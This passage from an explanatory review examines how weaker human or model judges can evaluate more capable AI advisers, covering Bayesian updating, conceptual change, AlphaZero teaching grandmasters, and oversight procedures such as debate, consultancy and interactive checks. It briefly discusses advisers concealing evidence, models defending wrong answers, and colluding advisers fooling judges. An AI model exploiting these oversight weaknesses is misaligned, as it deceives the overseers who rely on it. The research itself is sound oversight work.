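| | Much better adviser | Adviser who shares her mistakes |
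|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Her odds if she looks up the answers | 86 to 1 in favour | 600,000 to 1 against |
| Answers that match her own | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Her odds if she treats her own answers as correct | 600,000 to 1 against | 7 to 1 in favour |

She applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but more evidence only makes her more confident of the wrong conclusion. Nguyen's runaway echo chambers could form the same way.

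A judge who knew that she was right only 60% of the time could use that figure to estimate an adviser's accuracy from how often they agreed. If their errors were independent, their agreement rate would be 40% plus a fifth of the adviser's accuracy, so 59% agreement would imply an accuracy of 95%. But the method is weak, because an adviser no better than she is would agree with her on 52% of questions, and she would need about 200 questions to distinguish 52% from 59% with reasonable confidence. If the adviser might share her mistakes, she can infer even less from their agreement.

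Looking up a few answers is a better use of her time, especially where she and the adviser disagree. In 100 questions she would disagree with the 95% adviser on 41, and the adviser would be right on 38 of them. An adviser no better than she is would be right on only half of their disagreements. If she checked four disagreements and the adviser was right every time, she would have reason to think it more likely than not that this is the 95% adviser. She may be tempted to skip these checks because she feels she already knows the adviser is wrong.

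### Two theories of changing one's mind

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2010) proposes a model of how people respond when evidence seems to refute the theory they are using. A person assigns probabilities to several theories but acts on only the most likely one. If that theory gave a piece of news a probability above a certain threshold, she keeps the theory and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, she revises the probability of every theory in light of the news and adopts whichever is now the most likely. In Ortoleva's example, an investor relies on an economic model that made a financial crisis very improbable. When the crisis comes, she may question the model instead of adjusting her forecasts within it.

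Suppose the judge from the first example behaves like this, with a threshold of 5%. She starts by acting on the theory that the system is right 60% of the time. Under that theory, the probability of five correct answers in a row is 7.8%, so she keeps the theory. The probability of six in a row is 4.7%, so she returns to her list and finds that 95% is now the more likely figure.

| Correct answers in a row | Chance she gives the next answer of being right: Bayes' rule | Ortoleva's model |
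|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 71% | 60% |
| 5 | 78% | 60% |
| 6 | 82% | 95% |
| 10 | 92% | 95% |

She ignores the improvement for five questions and then overestimates how much she has learned. After six correct answers, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the better record at only 64%, but she acts as if it were certain. Such jumps may do little harm if they are rare. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows that someone who follows Bayes' rule except when she occasionally replaces a failed model stays nearly consistent over time, so a clever bettor could exploit her only for small sums.

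Ortoleva's model also covers events that the judge's theory had ruled out, where Bayes' rule gives no answer because it would require dividing by zero. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) describes a special case in which the judge has a ranked list of fallback theories and adopts the first one that allows what has happened. In both versions the replacement is already on her list, so neither explains how she could arrive at a theory she has never thought of.

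In *Hide or Surprise?*, Galperti (2015) asks how an adviser with a richer understanding would deal with someone who has wrongly ruled out some possibilities. In his main example, a lawyer wants a court to award her client as much as possible. The court is convinced that the damage was either $0 or $2,000, but the lawyer knows that $1,000 and $3,000 are also possible. If her evidence shows that the damage was either $1,000 or $2,000, the court concludes that it was $2,000, because it has already ruled out $1,000. The court looks for a new theory only if the evidence excludes both $0 and $2,000.

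Given the probabilities in the example, the average damage is $1,000, but a lawyer who always leaves the court's theory intact can get an average award of nearly $1,600, and one who sometimes overturns it can get nearly $1,800. The published version, *Persuasion* (Galperti, 2019), gives general conditions under which a persuader gains by changing a listener's worldview or by concealing the evidence against it. An adviser that understands a subject much better than the judge may therefore have no incentive to correct her, even if it never tells her anything false.

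The two theories differ most on evidence that is surprising but not impossible.

| Evidence | Bayes' rule | Ortoleva | Galperti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsurprising | Small adjustment | Small adjustment | Small adjustment |
| Very unlikely under the current theory | Larger adjustment | May adopt another theory | Adjusts within the current theory |
| Impossible under the current theory | No answer | Adopts the likeliest theory that allows it | Looks for another theory that allows it |

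If a judge is certain that no AI system can be right more than 60% of the time, Galperti's account implies that a long run of correct answers won't change her mind, because a system that is right 60% of the time could produce it by luck. On Ortoleva's account, a long enough run could change her mind. The belief that machines can't prove what mathematicians have tried and failed to prove is easier to overturn, because one verified proof is enough on either account.

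### How people react to surprises

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, created a small surprise of this kind in the laboratory. They had 344 students watch 20 draws from an urn with two kinds of ball and estimate the share of each. The researchers then revealed a hidden urn with a third kind and poured it into the first. Before the surprise, 327 of the students had set aside no probability for anything they had not yet seen, including most of those who knew that new balls might be added. Afterwards, the students lowered both original estimates but kept their ratio roughly the same. For example, someone who had estimated 40% and 60% might now say 32% and 48%, with 20% for the third kind.

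People can thus make room for an unforeseen possibility without discarding what they knew, but they don't always do so. Becker and colleagues' *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025) found that when the whole situation might have changed, participants eventually replaced their old view with a completely different one. This may matter when people switch AI systems. Someone who thinks of a new model as the old one with a few additions might carry over most of her beliefs about the old one when she should start afresh.

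People may also be slow to notice such a change. In the experiments in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, participants underreacted most when the environment was unstable and the signals were precise, and overreacted most when it was stable and the signals were noisy. Developers replace AI systems often, and a verified answer is a fairly precise signal, so underreaction seems the more likely mistake here.

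In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied advice from a system whose workings the judge doesn't know. (The "DGP", or data-generating process, is here whatever produces the advice.) They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each one was over 21. An AI then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimates.

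Participants left 79% of their estimates unchanged, but sometimes made large revisions when the AI contradicted a belief they had seemed sure of. When they had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less and the AI favoured that answer, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When their estimate had been just on the other side of 50% from the AI's, they moved it only about eight percentage points.

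Bayes' rule doesn't easily explain this. The AI said "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who weren't. If its errors were independent of the participant's, someone who started at 10% should have ended at about 23%, and someone who started at zero should have stayed there. Kovach and colleagues got a better overall fit from a model in which people find the belief closest to their own that is compatible with the recommendation, then settle between the two. For someone at 2.5% who hears "more likely over 21", the closest compatible belief is 50%. With the best-fitting weights, she would end at about 29%.

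Participants compromised instead of switching, so this isn't quite the paradigm change that Ortoleva describes. It does suggest that people who say they are certain often don't mean it, which makes the zero-probability trap less common than the mathematics might imply. The large revisions may also have been sensible. Participants' first estimates were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, so many of their most confident ones must have been too confident.

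In the experiment, telling people how good the adviser was had little effect. Half of the participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and saw its success rates for each age group with every recommendation. Afterwards they estimated its accuracy at 68%, compared with 67% among uninformed participants, and the two groups revised their estimates in much the same way. This casts doubt on Guo and colleagues' suggestion that accuracy figures may be enough to correct a judge. But the uninformed participants were already fairly close to the truth, so figures might do more for someone who believed that the AI was no better than chance.

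### When the judge's concepts are wrong

A chess player can learn from an engine's record that it is nearly always right and still see its best move as a blunder. She has to change her ideas about chess to see the move differently. Psychologists and educators call this *conceptual change* and have studied it mainly in people learning science.

Michelene Chi (2008), in *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, distinguishes errors by how much else a person must change to correct them. The example of £100 invested at 5% for 20 years illustrates two of her types. Someone who has misread the rate as 4% has a single false belief, and telling her the right rate corrects it. Someone who thinks that interest is paid only on the original £100 has a flawed mental model, a set of connected beliefs about how savings grow. If she hears that the answer is £265, she will probably suspect an arithmetical mistake.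 She needs to see how each year's interest earns interest in later years.

The third type is a mistake about what kind of thing something is. Chi's examples include students who think of heat or electric current as a substance, when each is a process. Correcting their individual statements does little good, because they interpret each correction as a fact about a substance. Chi thinks they first have to learn about the right category and then put heat or current in it.

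The specialists who expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be exactly 2 only had to revise a belief, because the answer, 9/4, lay between 2 and the exponent of the best known method. This may help explain why they accepted the answer so quickly once they had a proof, although they had to learn new ideas to understand the proof.

Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, listed four conditions under which people give up a central concept for another:

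- They are dissatisfied with the old one.
- They can understand the new one.
- The new one seems plausible to them.
- It looks fruitful, for example because it solves other problems or opens up new lines of inquiry.

A very capable adviser can have trouble with all four. A judge who scores the adviser by her own opinion counts its correct answers as errors when she disagrees with them, so she has no reason to be dissatisfied with her own views. She may not understand its ideas, and she judges whether they are plausible and promising using the concepts that need to change.

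Contrary evidence is often not enough to change someone's mind. In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) identified seven ways people respond to evidence that contradicts their theories. A chess player who believes that nobody should give up a queen for a bishop and a knight may still believe it after seeing an engine do so and win.

| Response | What the player might think |
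|---|---|
| Ignore the evidence | Nothing; she moves on to the next game |
| Reject it | The program must have malfunctioned |
| Exclude it from the theory's scope | That is computer chess and has nothing to do with how people play |
| Hold it in abeyance | Somebody will find the flaw eventually |
| Reinterpret it | White was already winning, and the sacrifice made no difference |
| Change the theory slightly | A queen sacrifice is all right if it leads to a quick checkmate |
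| Change the theory | What a piece is worth depends on what it can do in the position |

Only the last response replaces her theory, although several of the others may be right in a particular game. Players who give those other responses also need different kinds of help. A player who thinks the program malfunctioned could run the position on another engine. One who thinks White was already winning could try the same position without the sacrifice. Hearing the evaluation again would not force either player to give up her explanation.

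### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn concepts from a far more capable system comes from chess. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's leading grandmasters.

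The researchers first compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that were stronger along the chosen line, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. To see whether a concept was teachable, they used example positions to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, then tested it on new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe them as well or better, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

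Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then saw the continuations AlphaZero chose for the same puzzles, with no verbal explanation and no indication of which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
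|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line first moves it two squares further, provoking a pawn move by Black, before retreating it to the square the grandmaster chose. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and goes on developing other pieces. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn has moved, but loses if it hasn't. The grandmaster solved none of the four initial puzzles for this concept, and two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's play.

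Strong players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. They were surprised by the combination, and by how little weight AlphaZero gave to keeping material or getting the king to safety. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be read from the system's network, so the grandmasters shared many concepts with it. In Chi's terms, they were probably changing a mental model, and the grandmaster study doesn't show that people could learn an idea from a category they lack.

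The results are also less secure than they look, because there were only four participants and no comparison group that studied ordinary AlphaZero games instead. The earlier version of AlphaZero was tested with a comparison, and it learned much less from random positions than from the selected ones. The grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players at this level are less open to such priming. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters remembered the concepts later or played better because of them.

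An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives more detail about the failures. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters had learned the idea but still trusted more familiar strategies. In another puzzle, a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn move and rejected it because a rook move would let Black keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero had already accounted for the rook move and evaluated the rook as badly placed. Players can evidently start considering a better idea before they are willing to act on it.

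Even so, seeing how the moves continued gave the players in the study material from which to build an idea of their own, which a count of AlphaZero's correct answers could not have given them. A grandmaster who knew only that AlphaZero had been right on twelve puzzles would have had good reason to defer to it on the thirteenth, but no better chance of solving it alone.

### Which errors call for which remedy

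Step-by-step correction works well for a judge's beliefs about how often an adviser is right. The possibilities are easy to list, a few verified answers can change her beliefs a lot, and she doesn't need to understand the subject. Errors in her concepts are harder to correct this way because they affect how she interprets the evidence. The table gives a remedy for each kind of error, based partly on the calculations above and partly on research into teaching.

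| Error | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Misjudging how often the adviser is right | Verified answers to questions like the ones she will ask |
| Scoring the adviser by her own opinion | Outside checks, above all on disagreements |
| Ruling out something the adviser can do | A clear case that her theory doesn't allow, along with another theory that explains it |
| A single false fact about the subject | The correct fact |
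| A flawed mental model of the subject | Worked examples that show how the parts fit together |
| Putting something in the wrong category | Teaching the right category first |

A judge who only has to decide whether to follow advice usually gains more from correcting her beliefs about the adviser than from learning the subject. Suppose she studies and raises her own accuracy from 60% to 80%. If she disagrees with an adviser who is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the adviser is still almost five times as likely to be right, so she should usually still follow the advice. Studying matters more if she has to carry out the advice herself, catch the adviser's rare mistakes or manage without the adviser.

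This order of priorities depends on the judge being able to verify some answers. Where she can't verify any, as with many moral questions and research proposals, she can't build up a track record for the adviser, and a new model of the subject may be all it can offer. That is risky, because people can acquire a worse model as easily as a better one. *Using Models to Persuade* analyses what happens if people prefer whichever model best explains the events they already know about. A true model leaves chance events unexplained, so a false one designed to fit them can look more convincing, even to someone who has heard the true one. Competition between persuaders doesn't solve this, because it pushes them towards models that fit the past more closely. A judge can partly protect herself by getting predictions from a new model before the results are known, but only in subjects where results eventually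 arrive.

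## Procedures that help a weaker judge

Teaching a judge takes time, and correcting her view of an adviser requires verified answers, which may not exist. Scalable oversight methods instead mostly help a weaker judge by giving her an easier question than the original. Developers want these methods to help them decide whether to act on a system's answer, and to reward good answers in training rather than ones that only look good.

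Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of an AI system that draws up a conference timetable and claims that it contains no conflicts. An organiser may not have time to compare every session with every other. Several procedures would give her less to do:

- *Critique.* A model looks for faults in the answer. If it points out that Lee gives a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, the organiser only has to compare two entries.
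- *Consultancy.* One model argues for an answer, and the judge may question it. She has to decide whether its case holds up, with nobody to tell her what it left out.
- *Debate.* Two models argue for opposing answers. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The organiser decides who is right about Lee, not whether the whole timetable works.
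- *Disagreement resolution.* Two models that disagree look together for the *crux*, the point that divides them, and either may change its answer. If they differ only on whether back-to-back sessions count as a conflict, the organiser can settle that.

All of these procedures depend on faults in the advice showing up in something small enough for the judge to check. A persuasive argument can be false without containing any single step that an opponent can easily show to be wrong.

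### Early experiments with people

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about long stories that participants had too little time to read. People who could talk to the model did better than people without it or the model alone. In two early experiments, also from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions.

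Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success, finding that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped partly by bringing out evidence. Michael and colleagues found that many judges in consultancy went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

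Khan and colleagues also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate. The researchers had assigned the consultant the wrong answer for half the questions, and judges agreed with stronger consultants more often. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right on only 50% of questions, however much the consultant knew.

A real adviser usually chooses its own answer, so agreeing with it is a better policy than this design suggests. In *open consultancy*, the model picks the answer it defends, which makes it a fairer baseline for debate and a harder one to beat.

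### Answering when sure and deferring otherwise

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined Bowman and colleagues' transcripts to see where the gains had come from. Participants did best when they said nothing to the model. In 399 attempts at factual questions, those who ended up with the right answer had taken an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. These results do not support Bowman and colleagues' suggestion that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

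People probably talk longer about harder questions, so this doesn't show that cross-examination is useless. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gains came from a simpler strategy, in which participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. They found no such pattern for the stories, where participants could rarely have known the answer already.

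The strategy works when people and the model know different things. Suppose a person is sure of her answer on 30% of questions and right on 95% of those. She accepts the model's answer on the rest, and the model is equally accurate on the questions she is sure of and the ones she isn't.

| Model alone | Person using the strategy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.5% | +7.5 |
| 90% | 91.5% | +1.5 |
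| 99% | 97.8% | −1.2 |

The gain is 30% of the difference between her accuracy when she is sure and the model's accuracy. It disappears when the model's accuracy reaches 95%, and above that her confident answers make the results worse. She never catches an error on a question she couldn't have answered herself, and those are the errors it is most important for scalable oversight to catch.

### Two experiments by Recchia and colleagues

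Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with human judges, who knew the model was usually but not always right. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives the details.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then answered again, which took about seven minutes per question. The researchers had tested the model beforehand and chosen the questions so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four. Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation.

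Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its original answer. Participants who had not read the arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had read them scored 73%, which was not clearly different from either 69% or 75%.

Participants' final answers were right on 72 of the 192 questions where the model's original answer was wrong. Their overall score implies that their final answers were wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions where the model was originally right. In 40 of the 72 successes, they had drawn contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer from several of its replies. In another 20, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation, so they only had to follow it. Looking for contradictions will help less with a model whose mistakes are consistent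 with one another.

People who had read the arguments for both sides were more accurate on questions the model got wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on questions it got right. The arguments also made people more cautious. On average, those who had read them roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's answer, while people who hadn't read them multiplied the odds by five. The arguments did not detectably widen the gap between how far people moved towards the model's right answers and how far they moved towards its wrong ones, so they may have worked mainly by making people more sceptical.

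In the second experiment, people had more time and could check the model's claims. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions in the same subjects, for $17.50 per question. They first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then revised their estimates after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing anything from GPT-4.

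| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always accepting GPT-4's answer | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and guiding questions, then research | 73% |
| Research without AI | 73% |

The guiding questions did not help. Among the first 67 participants they seemed to do harm, with scores of 72% with the questions and 74% without. There was no such difference among the other 39, who had clearer instructions and earned a bonus of $15 for most correct answers. The quality of the questions may have been part of the problem. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

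Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. One participant found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and concluded that the AI must be correct.

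Some increase in confidence is reasonable, because finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right. But a search will sometimes find a contradiction, and then confidence should fall sharply. Over many wrong answers, the average confidence of someone who weighed both outcomes correctly would fall, at least in log odds, the scale Recchia and colleagues used. Participants' average confidence rose, so they seem to have read too much into finding nothing. However, the experiment included only 12 wrong answers, and the online evidence about those may have been unusually misleading.

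Results varied among the ten people who worked without AI. Two of them got 90% and 88% of the questions right, better than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but some people can evidently research such questions well without first seeing an AI's answer.

### Adding a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used AI models as judges. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the judge also read the stronger model's defence of its solution. In debate, the judge read both this defence and the view of a critic, who could agree or disagree with the solution. The stronger model also played the critic.

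Elasky and colleagues scored the labels with *macro-F1*, a measure from 0 to 100. It gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
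| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate worked, it cut judges' approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters in training because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning.

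In the pairs where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than a judge who saw only the solution, and that the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just reporting them. In the other pairs, the critic had no real advantage, and its presence seemed to make the judge check less. gpt-oss-20B did its own working in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Since there were only five pairs, it is plausible but not established that these differences determine whether debate helps.

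Judges in the successful pairs scored within three points of the critic, so they seem to have improved on the labels they would have given after seeing only the answer. But a developer could have got almost the same labels by using the critic's verdicts directly. The judge would add more if the critic might be dishonest, but critics in this experiment were free to give their real view.

The later rounds of debate made little difference in the successful pairs, where judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of solutions whether they saw the full debate or only the opening statements. A single critique may therefore be enough, and it takes less work.

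A weaker model can also write critiques for a stronger one to use. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a larger model revise its answers using a small model's comments. On a test of following instructions, the larger model's success rate rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. But the rate still reached 68.3% when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned correct answers into wrong ones, so much of the gain may have come from having a second attempt.

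### Letting the models settle their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with disagreement resolution on 620 expert-level questions, again with models as judges. The advisers were two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The study kept only questions on which the pair initially disagreed and one adviser was right. In debate, each adviser had to defend its first answer for five turns, while in disagreement resolution the advisers looked for the crux of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answer.

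| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading separate arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the better adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so choosing at random would have been right 50% of the time, about the same as debate. Disagreement resolution did much better, but on average it didn't beat following the better adviser. It beat the better adviser for GLM and Kimi (67.6% against 64.9%) but not for GPT-4o and Claude (56.5% against 64.4%).

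The judges had little to decide in disagreement resolution, because the advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of questions. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on how often the advisers agreed on the correct answer. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude often persuaded each other to accept the wrong answer. Judges were right on only about 38% of questions in this set, compared with 57% when they read the two advisers' separate arguments.

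This also explains why the benefit depended on the judge's ability. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude, the weakest judges scored an average of 6.3 points higher with disagreement resolution than with debate, but two stronger groups scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. Stronger judges could learn from a debate, and they lost that opportunity when the advisers agreed. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest. If two advisers colluded or shared an error, a judge who accepts whatever they agree on would not notice.

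### Models in place of human judges

Bowman, Michael, Recchia and their colleagues used people as judges in their experiments, and Khan and colleagues used both people and models. Elasky, Jiang, Jin and their colleagues used no human judges, and instead put a weaker model in the place of a person overseeing a stronger system.

Using models as judges lets researchers test many procedures on hundreds of questions with known answers and measure the capability gap precisely. It can also reveal faults in a procedure itself, such as a way of reaching agreement that leaves the judge nothing to decide. Some of the results apply directly to training, where developers already use models to grade other models.

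But experiments with model judges can't show how people would do. A model doesn't get tired or run short of time as a person does. It may know thousands of facts and still make logical slips that most adults would notice. A judge from the same model family as the adviser, as in all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, may also share the adviser's blind spots.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference. It also reports that judges who began with less confidence gained more from debate. If people use debates better than weak models do, failures with model judges may make debate look less useful than it is. Model judges could also make debate look more useful than it is, because a model can work through arguments that a person would skim.

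### Repeated checks and their two error rates

Zhang and colleagues ask what guarantee a person could have when she questions an AI system about a claim she can't verify as a whole. They build on *interactive proofs* from computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier. The verifier makes a series of small, unpredictable checks. She rejects the claim if any fails and accepts it once enough have passed. She doesn't need to know how the prover found its answer or whether the prover is honest.

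In the classical theory, the verifier never makes a mistake. People do, so Zhang and colleagues need limits on two error rates. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. A false claim is sure to be exposed only if the person does the check correctly and the check catches the error, so the chance that it passes is at most

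1 − c(1 − q)

Suppose an AI system claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives matrix C. The verifier can check this without doing the whole multiplication. She picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies B by it and then A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by the same column. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2. If she does the check correctly 98% of the time, a wrong matrix passes one check with a probability of at most 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, and five independent checks with a probability of at most 0.51⁵, or about 3.5%.

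The third column of the next table shows what happens if the errors are correlated. The same 2% of people misunderstand the method and pass every check, while everyone else makes no mistakes.

| Checks | Wrong matrix accepted, independent slips | Wrong matrix accepted, same people always err | Correct matrix accepted, independent slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 98% |
| 3 | 13% | 14% | 94% |
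| 5 | 3.5% | 5.1% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 82% |

With correlated errors, the chance of accepting a wrong matrix can't fall below 2%, however many checks people make. Each further pass is also weaker evidence that the matrix is correct. If a wrong matrix has already passed four checks, there is about a 25% chance that the person has misunderstood the method, and it will pass the fifth check 62% of the time instead of 51%. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee allows dependent checks only if the limits on both error rates hold whatever has happened before, so it doesn't cover a person who makes the same mistake every time.

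Errors that AI reviewers all miss set a similar limit. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), ten papers contained 100 planted errors. The best single model caught 71, all the systems together caught 93, and every system missed the other seven.

The last column shows how extra checks raise the risk of rejecting a correct matrix. It assumes that the AI always supplies what the person asks for, and that any slip leads her to reject the matrix. More checks let fewer wrong claims through but reject more true ones. Past a certain length, a review can't keep both kinds of error below their targets.

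The method also needs checks that have a good chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose the timetable has to satisfy 100 requirements and breaks only one. A random check then has a 1% chance of testing the broken requirement. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, the timetable must pass 332 random checks before her chance of accepting a bad one falls below 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be better. By contrast, one run of a reliable checker should expose any invalid step in a computer-checked proof.

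Whether people can carry out small checks reliably enough is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues assume their figures for human reliability. They cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each person judged only one step of an argument. People flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Tests for a procedure

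A procedure for helping a weaker judge should at least beat simple deference, which means accepting the model's answer every time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges in which a procedure had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. Fabien Roger, who introduced open consultancy, argues for a harder comparison, in which developers train the consultant to be convincing. A procedure that needs a second person should also beat the hybrid confirmation tree, which uses that person as an independent tiebreaker.

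A procedure should also help the judge where the model is wrong, without doing as much harm where the model is right. An overall score can hide whether it does, because a very capable model makes few mistakes. Researchers can test the procedure on planted errors instead, but these may be easier to catch than real ones. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question Claude Sonnet 4.6 about difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes (15%). When they told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 questions, Haiku accepted 12 of the answers (6%), or 18 (9%) when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model. Honest mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, which may explain the difference, though 47 cases are too few to be sure.

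Finally, the procedure should keep working as the capability gap grows and the questions get harder. On the science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On a much harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was correct. A stronger pair did better on the same exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5, accepted 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

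Engels and colleagues (2025) compared oversight in four games, including debate. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but the overseer's success rate fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. Recchia and colleagues point out that the debate questions stayed equally hard, so a more capable judge may have known more of the answers. A better test would keep the same judge while using stronger models and harder questions, and measure at each step how much the procedure improves on simply deferring to the model. If that improvement shrinks towards zero, as in the example of the person who answers only when she is sure, the procedure has probably been relying on what the judge already knew.
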